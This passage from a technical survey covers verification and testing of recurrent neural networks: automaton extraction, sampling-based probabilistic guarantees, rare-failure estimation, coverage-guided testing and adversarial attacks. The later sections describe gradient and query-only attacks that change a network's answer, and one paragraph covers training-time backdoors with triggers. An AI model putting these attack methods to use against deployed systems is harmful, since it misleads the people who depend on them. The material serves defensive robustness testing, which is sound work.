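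*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) avoids extracting the whole network by learning an automaton only for the strings that the network accepts and the property forbids. This set can be simple even when the network's language is complex. For example, if a network recognises balanced brackets perfectly and the property requires every a to have a later b, the set is empty, and a one-state automaton describes it. If the learned language is not empty, the network certainly violates the property, and the method returns actual violations. If it is empty, the method supports only a statistical claim that the network satisfies the property.

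### What a sound abstraction would require

For an inclusion check, the automaton does not have to match the network. An over-approximation, which accepts at least every string the network accepts, is enough. A partition of the hidden states gives one if it meets three conditions:

- The cells together contain every hidden state the network can reach.
- For each cell and letter, there is a transition to every cell that any hidden state in the first cell can reach by reading that letter.
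- A cell is final if the network accepts in any of its hidden states.

The leaky network meets them with two cells. Suppose it again reads a as 3 and b as 0, but now accepts if its state is below 3. Its state stays in [0, 6), which splits into a low cell [0, 3) and a high cell [3, 6). Reading a takes the low cell to [3, 4.5) and the high cell to [4.5, 6), both inside the high cell. Reading b takes them to [0, 1.5) and [1.5, 3), both inside the low cell. The result is exactly the two-state automaton A, so this network provably accepts only strings in which every a has a later b.

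Suppose the network instead accepts if its state is below 4. The high cell then contains both accepting and rejecting states, so it must be final, and the automaton accepts a and aa. The string a is a real violation because it brings the state to 3, but aa is spurious because it brings the state to 4.5. Splitting the high cell at 4 would remove this spurious counterexample.

A cell's image may overlap many other cells, so a cell can need several transitions for the same letter. The boxes, zonotopes and stars used in reachability analysis can bound the image of a whole cell, but loose bounds add transitions that the network cannot make. A network with hundreds of hidden values may also need an enormous number of cells. Neither Weiss and colleagues' single sample per cell nor Mayr and Yovine's random test meets the second condition.

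Merging two hidden states introduces no error if they are identical. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks that track whether the number of 1s seen so far is odd or even. It treats each hidden vector as a state. If two sequences lead to the same vector, the network must produce the same outputs for both on all later inputs. If the vectors are only close, the difference between them can grow later when the network is not contracting.

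### Automata for numbers, probabilities and actions

A finite automaton needs a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks take real numbers as input. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label the transitions with intervals instead of letters. Their algorithm learns from recorded runs and makes no queries. It first arranges the runs in a tree, treating numbers from the same preset range alike. It then merges states that give the same answer and whose hidden states point in similar directions.

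The resulting automaton accepts every recorded string that the network accepted. It may also accept strings that the network rejects, and it can miss strings that the network accepts if too few runs were recorded. For networks trained on the Tomita grammars and on real-valued versions of those grammars, the automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on all test strings. However, the real-valued versions depend only on whether each number is negative, so they are effectively still two-letter languages.

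Recurrent language models assign probabilities to strings, which a yes-or-no automaton cannot represent. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition and multiplies the numbers along a run. For example, if a single state produces a and b with probability 0.45 each and stops with probability 0.1, the string ab has a probability of about 0.02. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention two methods for extracting such automata from recurrent networks. The method of Ayache and colleagues uses no equivalence queries. Okudono and colleagues use a variant of L* that fits a regression to the network's hidden states to decide which strings to test first.

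*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts controllers from agents that see only part of their surroundings. The controllers choose actions according to learned probabilities. One method applies Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm, to recorded observations and actions. The other trains a recurrent network with a special encoding of its hidden states. Both are designed to match the original agent's decisions on sampled runs as closely as possible, so they do not guarantee a match on other runs.

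*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network to make extraction easier. It aims to produce an accurate transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads, rather than to explain an existing network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes two ways to obtain a discrete controller: grouping nearby hidden states, and gradually pushing soft transitions towards definite ones. Its equivalence proofs concern the extracted controllers and carry over to the networks only under additional conditions. Engineers do not need those conditions if they deploy the extracted machine in place of the network, because a model checker's result then applies to the system that runs. The remaining drawback is any performance lost in the extraction.

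## What random sampling can guarantee

Random sampling can check a property directly on the network, without an intermediate automaton. Suppose a tester draws N sequences independently from a chosen distribution, and let p be the probability that a sequence from this distribution violates the property. The number of violations among the N sequences limits how large p can plausibly be.

### Two sample sizes

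Suppose no run fails. If p were larger than ε, each run would pass with probability below 1 − ε, so all N would pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ gives

N = ln(1/δ) / ε.

After that many runs without a failure, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most ε.

Estimating p itself takes more runs. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the observed share of failures p̂ lies far from p:

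P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| ε | δ | Runs to estimate p within ε | Failure-free runs to show p ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,500 | 460 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 16.6 million | 15,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 1.8 trillion | 3 million |

Testers sometimes use more strings than they need. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) uses Hoeffding's formula to set the number of test strings. With ε = δ = 0.0005, the values used in the paper, this means up to 16.6 million strings. The program reports success only when no string has failed, so about 15,200 strings would support the same conclusion.

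The repeated tests inside L* use a smaller number of strings, (ln(1/δ) + (q + 1) ln 2) / ε, where q is the number of earlier equivalence queries. Every new test is another chance for a wrong automaton to pass by luck. The (q + 1) ln 2 term limits that chance to δ/2 in the first test, δ/4 in the second and so on, for a total of at most δ. With the same ε and δ, the first test needs about 16,600 strings and the eleventh about 30,500.

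Hoeffding-type bounds are standard in this field. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, uses one to link ε, δ and the number of samples, and Marzari and Marchesini apply Hoeffding's inequality to sampled hidden states.

If a few runs fail, a more exact calculation is available. With k failures in N runs, the upper limit on p is the largest e for which

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(N, j) e^j (1 − e)^(N−j) ≥ δ.

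The sum is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is e. With δ = 0.0005, three failures in 15,200 runs give an upper bound of about 0.00092 on the true failure rate p. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality places p within 0.0165 of the observed rate.

None of these formulas contains n, the number of hidden values, or T, the number of steps, so a larger network or a longer sequence makes each run slower but does not increase the number of runs needed. One step of a plain network takes about n² multiplications for the hidden state. For 128 neurons and 100 steps, 15,200 runs take about 25 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. An exact search over the same steps could have to check up to 2^12,800 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested LSTMs on a communication protocol and an online shop, sampling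 time grew linearly with string length.

### Failures too rare to find

n and T do not appear in the formulas because the tester fixes ε in advance. Finding a particular failure takes more runs when p is smaller, and p can shrink very quickly as the horizon grows.

Take the accumulator with inputs drawn independently and uniformly from [−3, 3], and the claim that its output stays below 14 for five steps. The claim is false, since five inputs of 3 produce 15. Write each input as 3 − u_t, with u_t between 0 and 6. The output can reach 14 only at step 5, and only if u_1 + … + u_5 ≤ 1. The points that satisfy this fill one corner of a five-dimensional cube. The corner has volume 1/5! and the cube 6⁵, so

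p = 1 / (5! · 6⁵) = 1/933,120.

A test with 15,200 runs would miss this failure more than 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs ln(20)/p runs, or about 2.8 million. The same calculation works at any horizon T of at least two steps if the limit is 1 below the true maximum of 3T:

| Steps | Limit | Probability of a violation | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at a million runs per second |
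|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 72 | 216 | under a millisecond |
| 3 | 8 | 1 in 1,296 | 3,900 | 4 milliseconds |
| 5 | 14 | 1 in 933,120 | 2.8 million | 3 seconds |
| 7 | 20 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 70 minutes |
| 10 | 29 | 1 in 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 21 years |

The failing sequences are no more complicated at ten steps than at two, because every input in them is close to 3. A mixed-integer solver can find one from the equations, but a random sampler doesn't use the fact that larger inputs come closer to a violation.

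Random sampling cannot be expected to find a violation that has probability zero. For example, the claim that the output stays below 15 for five steps fails only when all five inputs are exactly 3, and a uniform draw from the real numbers has no chance of producing them. Liang and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem when they estimated what fraction of an output set satisfies a property. Their verifier samples points from a polyhedron that encloses the true set, and they require the polyhedron to have the same dimension as the set. If it had more dimensions, a random point would almost never land in the set, and the estimate would come out as 0/0.

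### The choice of distribution

Every probability above assumes a distribution that the tester chose. In the string sampler of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, this distribution depends on the stopping probability s, since a string reaches length ℓ with probability (1 − s)^ℓ. With s = 0.1, about 0.5% of strings reach 50 letters. Lowering s to 0.01 raises this to about 60% but makes short strings rarer. A particular two-letter string over a five-letter alphabet comes up once in about 310 draws with s = 0.1, and once in about 2,550 with s = 0.01. The guarantee is valid with either setting, but it applies only to the distribution of strings which that setting produces.

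Khmelnitsky and colleagues also compared ways of choosing test strings. They checked 138 specifications of LSTMs with an algorithm that learns an automaton and tests it as it goes, changing only how it picked test strings. Drawing letters uniformly at random found violations of 94 specifications. Generating strings from the current automaton found violations of 109, in less than half the average time. A search that favoured strings near the LSTM's decision boundary found violations of only 30.

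The better result comes with a weaker guarantee. When the automaton generates the strings, the error rate describes the strings it tends to produce, which may differ greatly from those the network will read in use. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also made repeated strings less likely, so the draws were not independent, although the formulas require them to be. The search for undecided strings is not random sampling, so its failure to find a violation supports no statement about p.

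A test set is also a sample. The e-mail LSTM from Weiss and colleagues made no errors on a test set of 2,000 strings. If those strings were drawn independently from one distribution, the LSTM's error rate on that distribution is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The LSTM wrongly accepts "25.net", but its error rate can still be within that bound.

The difference is clearest when a network must resist an attacker. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-adversarially robust on a string if a randomly drawn variant of the string changes the network's answer with probability below ε. In one set of tests they used ε = 0.01. Their strings had up to 500 letters, with up to five changes allowed. With a two-letter alphabet, a string of length 500 has about 255 billion variants that differ from it in exactly five places. An attacker needs only one that fools the network, but if all of them are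 equally likely, up to 2.5 billion could do so without violating the guarantee.

### Monte Carlo tests of text models

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity from random samples. In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) applied them to two recurrent networks that predict the next character of a text. They described each network as a labelled transition system, which consists of states, the moves between them and labels for what is true in each state. A state safety property must hold in each state taken alone, while a temporal safety property concerns the order of states along a run.

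In a comparison of sampled estimates with the entire state space, an accurate estimate for state properties usually required sampling only a small fraction of the model, but temporal properties required up to 20% of the computations. One reason may be that a single state is enough to check a state property, while a temporal property requires a whole run.

The percentages are probably a poor guide to larger networks. By the formulas above, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on how many states or runs exist, so the same sample would be a smaller fraction of a larger model. Both networks did badly, especially on temporal properties, and Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. Sampling is well suited to detecting frequent failures like these because they show up after a few runs.

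### Estimating rare failures by splitting

Plain sampling is a poor way to measure a low failure rate p. Seeing one violation takes about 1/p runs on average, and estimating p to within about 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 93 million for the five-step accumulator. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of runs with multilevel splitting, a method physicists introduced in 1951 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier.

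The method needs a score s(x) for each input x, where s(x) ≥ 0 means a violation and higher values below zero mean that the input comes closer to one. For the accumulator with a limit of 14, the score can be h_5 − 14. Splitting places levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 on the way to a violation and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

p = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

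Webb and colleagues choose the levels during the run:

1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fraction ρ of the inputs, for example the best tenth, reaches it. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change each copy in a series of M small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the level. For a uniform distribution, also reject any step that leaves the allowed range.
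5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the fractions together.

With ρ = 0.1, the five-step accumulator needs six levels. A tenth of the inputs survive each of the first five levels and about 10.7% survive the last, which gives a probability of 0.1⁵ × 0.107 ≈ 1/933,120. The last three levels correspond to outputs of about 12.5, 13.4 and 14. The ten-step example needs 15 levels. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of samples plain sampling needs grows with 1/p.

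Each level takes many runs of the network, though. Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, so the random steps between two levels take ten million runs. At those settings, the five-step accumulator takes about 50 million runs, which is more than plain sampling needs to find one violation. The ten-step accumulator takes about 140 million, whereas plain sampling needs 6.6 × 10¹⁴. Webb and colleagues also found that M mattered little when ρ was 0.1, so a tester could often use fewer steps.

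One test of splitting used a small feed-forward network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 328 of 500 properties hold for this network and 172 do not. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property took about three minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172 violations. Splitting found all 172 and typically took three seconds. Neither method reported a violation where none existed. On an image classifier with about two million weights, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling with five million inputs took about an hour. The two methods' estimates agreed.

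If a property holds, the level never reaches zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a threshold P_min and report an estimate of zero. This answer is weaker than an (ε, δ) guarantee because the method duplicates samples, and the random steps may not spread the copies out enough. The estimate is unbiased only if the sampling at every level is perfect. A reported violation is always real, since the method returns the input that causes it.

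Webb and colleagues tested only feed-forward networks, but the method just has to run the network, so it also works for sequences of fixed length. It needs a graded score, because if a tester sees only "accept" or "reject", all passing inputs score the same and the tester cannot set intermediate levels between them and a violation. Splitting can also fail if the violations are far from the inputs with the highest scores, because the surviving copies then gather away from the violations. The accumulator is an easy case because increasing an input never moves the output away from the limit. Webb and colleagues do not recommend the method against an effective adversary, who may find violations whose probability is below P_min or even zero.

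### Reachable sets from samples

Testers can also use samples to estimate where a network's states or outputs will lie, without fixing a limit in advance. The simplest estimate for the accumulator is the interval from 0 to the largest output seen. After 15,200 runs of five steps, the tester can be 99.95% confident that a new run has a probability of at most 0.0005 of exceeding this maximum. But in half of such experiments the maximum would be below 12.9, although the true limit is 15.

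Scenario optimisation generalises this idea. It finds the smallest set of a chosen shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, that contains N sampled outcomes. To make the set smaller, the user may discard the k outcomes that enlarge it most. If the shape has d adjustable parameters and the optimisation problem is convex, the set misses a new outcome with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, whenever

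C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

With one parameter and nothing discarded, the left-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as for a test without failures. At ε = δ = 0.0005, an interval with two free ends (d = 2) requires about 20,000 runs, and a box around 64 hidden values, which has 128 free ends, requires about 337,000. The number of runs here therefore grows with the size of the hidden state, but going from one parameter to 128 multiplies it by only about 22.

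For shapes that make the problem non-convex, the wait-and-judge method removes each sample in turn, solves the problem again and counts how many samples affect the solution. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends the simpler holdout method, which fits the set to some of the samples, then counts how many fresh samples fall outside it. The formula for k failures in N runs turns this count into a bound on the miss rate. The set can have any shape, even one defined by a neural network.

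In tests on a nonlinear oscillator with 3,000 samples and δ = 10⁻⁹, the holdout method used 1,500 samples for fitting and 1,500 for testing, and bounded the miss rate at 1.8% in 10 to 15 seconds. Wait-and-judge used all 3,000 for fitting and gave a bound of 3.5% after about 22 minutes. For a simulated drone with six state variables, the best holdout bound was 1.9% in under a minute, while wait-and-judge gave 5.1% after about five and a half hours. An uneven split works badly. With only ten test samples, the holdout bound was 87.4%, the lowest that ten tests can give at that confidence.

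Conformal prediction adjusts an existing set. It gives each possible outcome a score, such as its distance outside the set, and computes the scores of K fresh samples. The new limit is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. A new outcome's score falls within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over all the samples the user might have drawn. With K = 999 and α = 0.05, for example, the limit on the accumulator is the 950th smallest output.

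A set of samples may give more or less coverage than the average. For a continuous score, the coverage follows the distribution Beta(K + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(K + 1)α⌋. In the example this is Beta(950, 50), so about 19 in 20 sets of samples give coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%. The distribution is the same for every network and horizon.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, prove that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with discarding produce the same set when their parameters match. The holdout method instead leaves the set unchanged and counts violations afterwards. Users of conformal prediction have to fix α before seeing the data. To choose it from the observed count, they must divide δ among all K + 1 possible counts, which weakens the bound. For the oscillator with δ = 10⁻⁹, the average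 bound with 1,500 samples was 2.80% for conformal prediction and 2.26% for the holdout method. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.84% and 0.73%.

Conformal prediction can also shrink a set that was already accurate. At α = 0.05 and with 1,047 samples, it reduced the volume of one such set by 3.2, while scenario optimisation reduced it by only 0.2. This shrinkage is a drawback in a safety check, since the original set had missed far fewer than 5% of outcomes. Dietrich and colleagues generally prefer the holdout method for checking a set, and scenario optimisation for constructing a set and its guarantee together.

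*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a conformal method for neural networks, by Hashemi and colleagues, that builds a box around a network's outputs from sampled inputs, with a guarantee that depends on the distribution of those inputs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) combines samples with set propagation. It fits a linear model to data, uses conformal prediction to bound the model's error, and propagates zonotopes through the model.

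If each of the T steps in a sequence has its own set, and each set misses at most a fraction ε of runs, then up to a fraction Tε of runs may fall outside the sets at some step. A tester can avoid the factor of T by counting a run as a miss if it leaves the sets at any step.

### A small probability can hide a large distance

A set that misses only 0.05% of outcomes may still be far from complete, as the accumulator's sampled maximum shows. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculate how many samples are needed to recover a set's actual shape. They measure accuracy by Hausdorff distance, which is at most r if every point of each set lies within r of the other.

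They study systems that develop in continuous time from a random starting state. L limits how quickly nearby states can separate, so two states can move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T. To place a sample within r of some final state, it is therefore enough to draw a starting state within e^(−LT)r of the matching one. If the starting set has the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius R, such a small neighbourhood may hold only about (e^(−LT)r/R)^n of that volume. Covering every neighbourhood takes roughly the inverse of this fraction, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

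N ≈ (e^(LT) R / r)^n.

This upper bound requires a starting set without thin spikes and a distribution that gives every part of it enough probability. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. With fewer than

(e^(LT) R / r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

independent samples, every method of estimating the set misses the accuracy r with probability above δ on at least one system in the class. For LT = 1, r = R/10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 213 samples in two dimensions and 250 billion in ten. Doubling the horizon in the ten-dimensional case multiplies the number by about 22,000.

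The theorem is about the worst system in a class, so a particular network may need far fewer samples. It also does not cover recurrent networks that receive a new random input at each step, but these can be just as hard. For the accumulator, a sampler needs the same 6.6 × 10¹⁴ runs as before to get within 1 of the true maximum after ten steps with 95% probability.

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues argue that enlarging the sampled set by a safety margin can guarantee that it contains everything only if there is a known limit on how quickly states can separate. Even with such a limit, they argue, a useful margin requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the state's dimension.

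The lower bound applies only to independent samples, so a method that chooses each new run based on earlier ones could need fewer runs than the bound. Liu and colleagues tried such targeted sampling on a simulated robot arm with different numbers of joints. It needed fewer runs than uniform sampling, but the number still rose steeply with the dimension.

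## Test generation guided by coverage and attacks

Random sampling estimates how often a network fails. A tester who only wants examples of failures can search for them instead, using the result of each run to decide what to try next. The search needs no input distribution, because one failing input is enough to refute the claim that the network never fails. But it does not measure the failure rate, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none, since a better search might still find one.

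*Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the same division in ordinary software. Debug testing looks for as many failures as possible so that developers can fix them, while operational testing measures reliability on typical inputs. For recurrent networks, debug testing mostly means coverage-guided testing, which looks for inputs that make the network behave in new ways, or attacks, which push the output towards a wrong answer.

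### What coverage counts

In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. This measure is little use for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a finer criterion, which splits the range of values each neuron takes on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.

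These criteria ignore the order of events, and simple neuron coverage is easy to achieve. In an LSTM that reads digit images row by row, 5,000 test images made from a single digit class covered 93% of the hidden neurons. Huang and colleagues therefore built a tool, testRNN, with three criteria for LSTMs. The first two use a scale on which 0 is the smallest value in the training data and 1 is the largest.

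- Boundary coverage has one condition per step. In the experiments, a test meets it if the average forget gate reaches 0.8, so that the network keeps an unusually large share of its old cell state.
- Step-wise coverage requires a large change in the hidden state, at least 0.6 on the scale. The tool adds up the positive values and the negative values separately and measures how far each sum moves. From (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.4), the sums move by 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 0.7 before scaling.
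- Temporal coverage follows the absolute value of the hidden state's sum over time. The tool cuts this curve into five segments and labels the average of each as low, medium or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns.

For the digits, testRNN examined steps 4 to 24, so it had only 21 boundary and 21 step-wise conditions. *RNN-Test* (2019), by Guo, Zhao and colleagues, has a simpler criterion, under which a hidden neuron is covered once it has the largest value in the hidden state at some step.

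*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019; not the Cert-RNN team) counts regions of the hidden state. It records the hidden states that the training data produce and finds the k directions in which they vary most. It then cuts each direction into m intervals, which gives m^k cells. State coverage is the share of the cells visited by the training data that the tests also visit, and transition coverage is the same share for moves between cells. With k = 3 and m = 10, the training images took a digit-reading LSTM through 632 of the 1,000 cells and 6,186 different transitions. Another criterion counts cells just outside the region that the training data visit. This model of cells and transitions cannot support a proof, because it omits any transition that the training data never triggered.

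Both tools read the network's internal values at every step, so they are not strictly black-box, though they do not reason about its equations.

### How the search works

DeepStellar starts with a pool of inputs that the network classifies correctly, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Make slightly altered copies, for example by rotating an image or changing its brightness.
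3. Run the network on each copy. If the answer is wrong, record a failure.
4. If the answer is right and the copy reaches a new cell or transition, add the copy to the pool.

The third step assumes that the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. testRNN accepts only copies within a fixed distance of the seed. For text, it replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps and deletes words. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier tool for speech recognition, limited how often volume, speed and clarity could change, so that people would still understand the recording.

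When random changes no longer raise coverage, testRNN switches to a genetic algorithm. It takes the test that comes closest to meeting an unmet condition, makes altered copies, keeps the closest ones and repeats. If a condition requires a value of 0.8 and the best test has reached 0.7, the algorithm keeps a copy that reaches 0.75.

In *testRNN*, the first paper on the tool, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain that testRNN stops when it reaches a coverage level or number of tests that the user chooses. DeepStellar's experiments ran for six hours, by which time coverage had almost stopped rising. Neither stopping rule gives an upper bound on the number of remaining faults. The first version of testRNN deliberately avoided using coverage as a target, to keep the search from meeting the coverage criteria without testing the network well, but the later genetic algorithm does target coverage.

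### What the tools found

Huang and colleagues tested four LSTMs. Three classified digits, film reviews and videos of human actions, and the fourth predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Each search started from 200 seeds and generated 10,000 tests, or 2,000 for the molecules. In each pair of numbers, the first comes from random changes alone and the second from random changes with the genetic algorithm added.

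| Network | Step-wise coverage | Temporal coverage | Failures | Seeds with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 52%, 100% | 66%, 79% | 226, 244 | 18, 32 |
| Film reviews | 40%, 58% | 77%, 82% | 308, 367 | 88, 97 |
| Molecules | 100%, 100% | 91%, 95% | 812, 834 | 190, 194 |
| Videos | 90%, 100% | 31%, 66% | 3,613, 4,201 | 112, 156 |

On the digits, the genetic algorithm found only 8% more failures, but they came from 32 different seeds instead of 18. Larger alterations may explain part of this gain, since the average change to a failing image also grew by 27%.

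Du, Xie and colleagues tested an LSTM and a GRU that classify digits, starting from 100 seeds. They guided the search by state coverage or by transition coverage, and compared both with random testing and DeepTest. DeepTest unrolls the network and guides the search by neuron coverage. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Search | LSTM states | LSTM transitions | LSTM failures | GRU states | GRU transitions | GRU failures |
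|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

State-guided testing found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM, but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Each distinct failing image counts as a failure, so thousands of the failures may be variants of the same few seeds.

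A coverage percentage also depends on how finely the tool divides the states. When DeepCruiser tested the speech recogniser DeepSpeech for 12 hours, state coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2% with each direction split into ten intervals, and from 5.5% to 28.4% with a hundred.

### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Suppose a tester checks whether the accumulator's output stays below 14 for five steps, and divides the accumulator's states into five cells of width 3. The inputs 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 take it from 0 through 3, 6, 9 and 12, so this test visits every cell without finding a violation. With cells of width 1, the top cell, from 14 to 15, contains only violations, so full coverage requires finding one. A guided search would reach that cell much sooner than random sampling, because it keeps each sequence that reaches a higher cell and alters it. In a trained network, though, nobody knows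 in advance which cells contain failures, and failing and passing inputs can visit the same cells.

In DeepStellar's results, higher coverage did not always come with more failures. On the LSTM, random testing covered 74% of transitions and found 2,219 failures, while state-guided testing covered 53% and found 87,596. The two guided searches reached the same state coverage, but one found twice as many failures as the other.

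Huang and colleagues compared testRNN and DeepStellar using a fixed number of tests. On a digit classifier, 100,000 random alterations in testRNN reached 57% to 70% coverage on its three criteria and found 1,778 failures. The genetic algorithm reached 100% on all three and found 1,830 failures, 3% more. DeepStellar's guided searches found 1,588 and 1,661, fewer than testRNN's random alterations did. How a tool alters inputs may therefore matter more than the coverage it reaches.

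In DeepCruiser's tests, altered recordings that took the network through different states than the original did tended to have more transcription errors. A stronger distortion can produce both effects, so this does not show that new states cause errors. Du, Xie and colleagues later started with 100 recordings and added either mildly altered recordings or an equal number of deliberate attacks. With a coarse grid, the mild alterations raised state coverage from 67.9% to 74.5% and the attacks raised it to 74.1%, so state coverage did not distinguish them. With a finer grid, coverage rose from 13.7% to 26.0% with the mild alterations and to 35.4% with the attacks.

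Doubts about coverage also appear in the wider literature on neural networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys studies that compare coverage with error detection, robustness, fairness and input variety, and describes the empirical evidence as generally discouraging. Researchers continue to propose and dispute new criteria. *DeepCover* (2024) extracts state machines from recurrent networks and scores them higher than DeepStellar's on its measure of quality, but a better model of the network does not by itself show that coverage finds more faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a newer criterion that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of values.

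Huang and colleagues reply that coverage does not have to correlate strongly with adversarial examples, which are small alterations to an input that change the network's answer. They say the aim is a varied set of natural tests that can expose several kinds of fault, especially when nobody knows which inputs the network will receive in use. This aim is reasonable, but the argument is partly circular because they count higher coverage as one measure of variety. The rise from 18 to 32 seeds with failures is better evidence because it does not depend on the coverage criteria.

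Coverage rises when the inputs are more varied. testRNN's boundary coverage was 10% when all the seeds were images of one digit and 95% when they included all ten digits. Low coverage can therefore be a sign that a test set is too narrow, even if high coverage is weak evidence that the network is safe.

Coverage under these criteria can also rise when inputs trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in training that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer when a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Huang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a backdoor that worked on every test image containing the trigger. For one class, adding images with the trigger to the training images raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25%, while adding clean test images left it unchanged. However, the experimenters already had images with the trigger, and a tester looking for an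 unknown backdoor would not have them.

### Attacks with gradients

An attack tries to change the answer directly. Let s be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that the attack succeeds when s rises above zero. The gradient of s shows how a small change in each input would affect it. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the sequence, as it does in training. A simple attack then repeats

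x_t ← x_t + η · sign(∂s/∂x_t)

for every step t, where η is a small step size, and moves any input that leaves the allowed range back to its edge.

For the accumulator and the limit of 14, s can be h_5 − 14. If all five inputs start at 1, the gradient of s with respect to each input is 1. With η = 0.5, four updates raise every input to 3 and the output to 15, which is above the limit. Random sampling would probably need millions of runs to find such a violation.

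The attack can also get stuck. If it starts from the inputs 1, −3, 1, 1, 1, the sum at the second step is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Small changes to the first two inputs then have no effect, so their gradients are zero. The attack raises the other three inputs to 3 and stops at an output of 9, although violations exist. Restarting from different inputs helps, but no number of failed restarts proves that the network is safe.

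Ko and colleagues list gradient attacks on recurrent networks for text classification, translation and speech recognition. Text is harder to attack than sound because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount such as 0.01, and has to use the gradient to decide which words to replace. Huang and colleagues found that film reviews altered this way were often hard to understand.

They also found that gradient attacks tend to produce similar failures. They measured variety as the average cosine similarity between pairs of changes to the same image, with the sign reversed. A score of −1 means that all the changes point in the same direction, and higher scores mean more variety. For one digit image, the gradient attack scored −0.598, DeepStellar −0.468 and testRNN −0.277. The order was the same for a second image, but two images are a small sample.

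### Attacks with queries alone

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it if the network returns scores. The attacker runs the network once with one input number slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, then divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs. This takes two runs for each number in the sequence, so a digit image with 784 pixels needs 1,568 runs per update. The number of runs grows with the length of the sequence but does not depend on the number of hidden neurons, which affects only the time each run takes.

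If the network returns only a label, small changes usually have no visible effect, so the attacker has to try larger ones. testRNN works this way when it makes random changes without measuring coverage. A genetic search can also run on queries alone if it ranks inputs by the network's scores instead of its internal values. For text, an attacker can delete words one at a time to find which ones affect the score most, then replace those.

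### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

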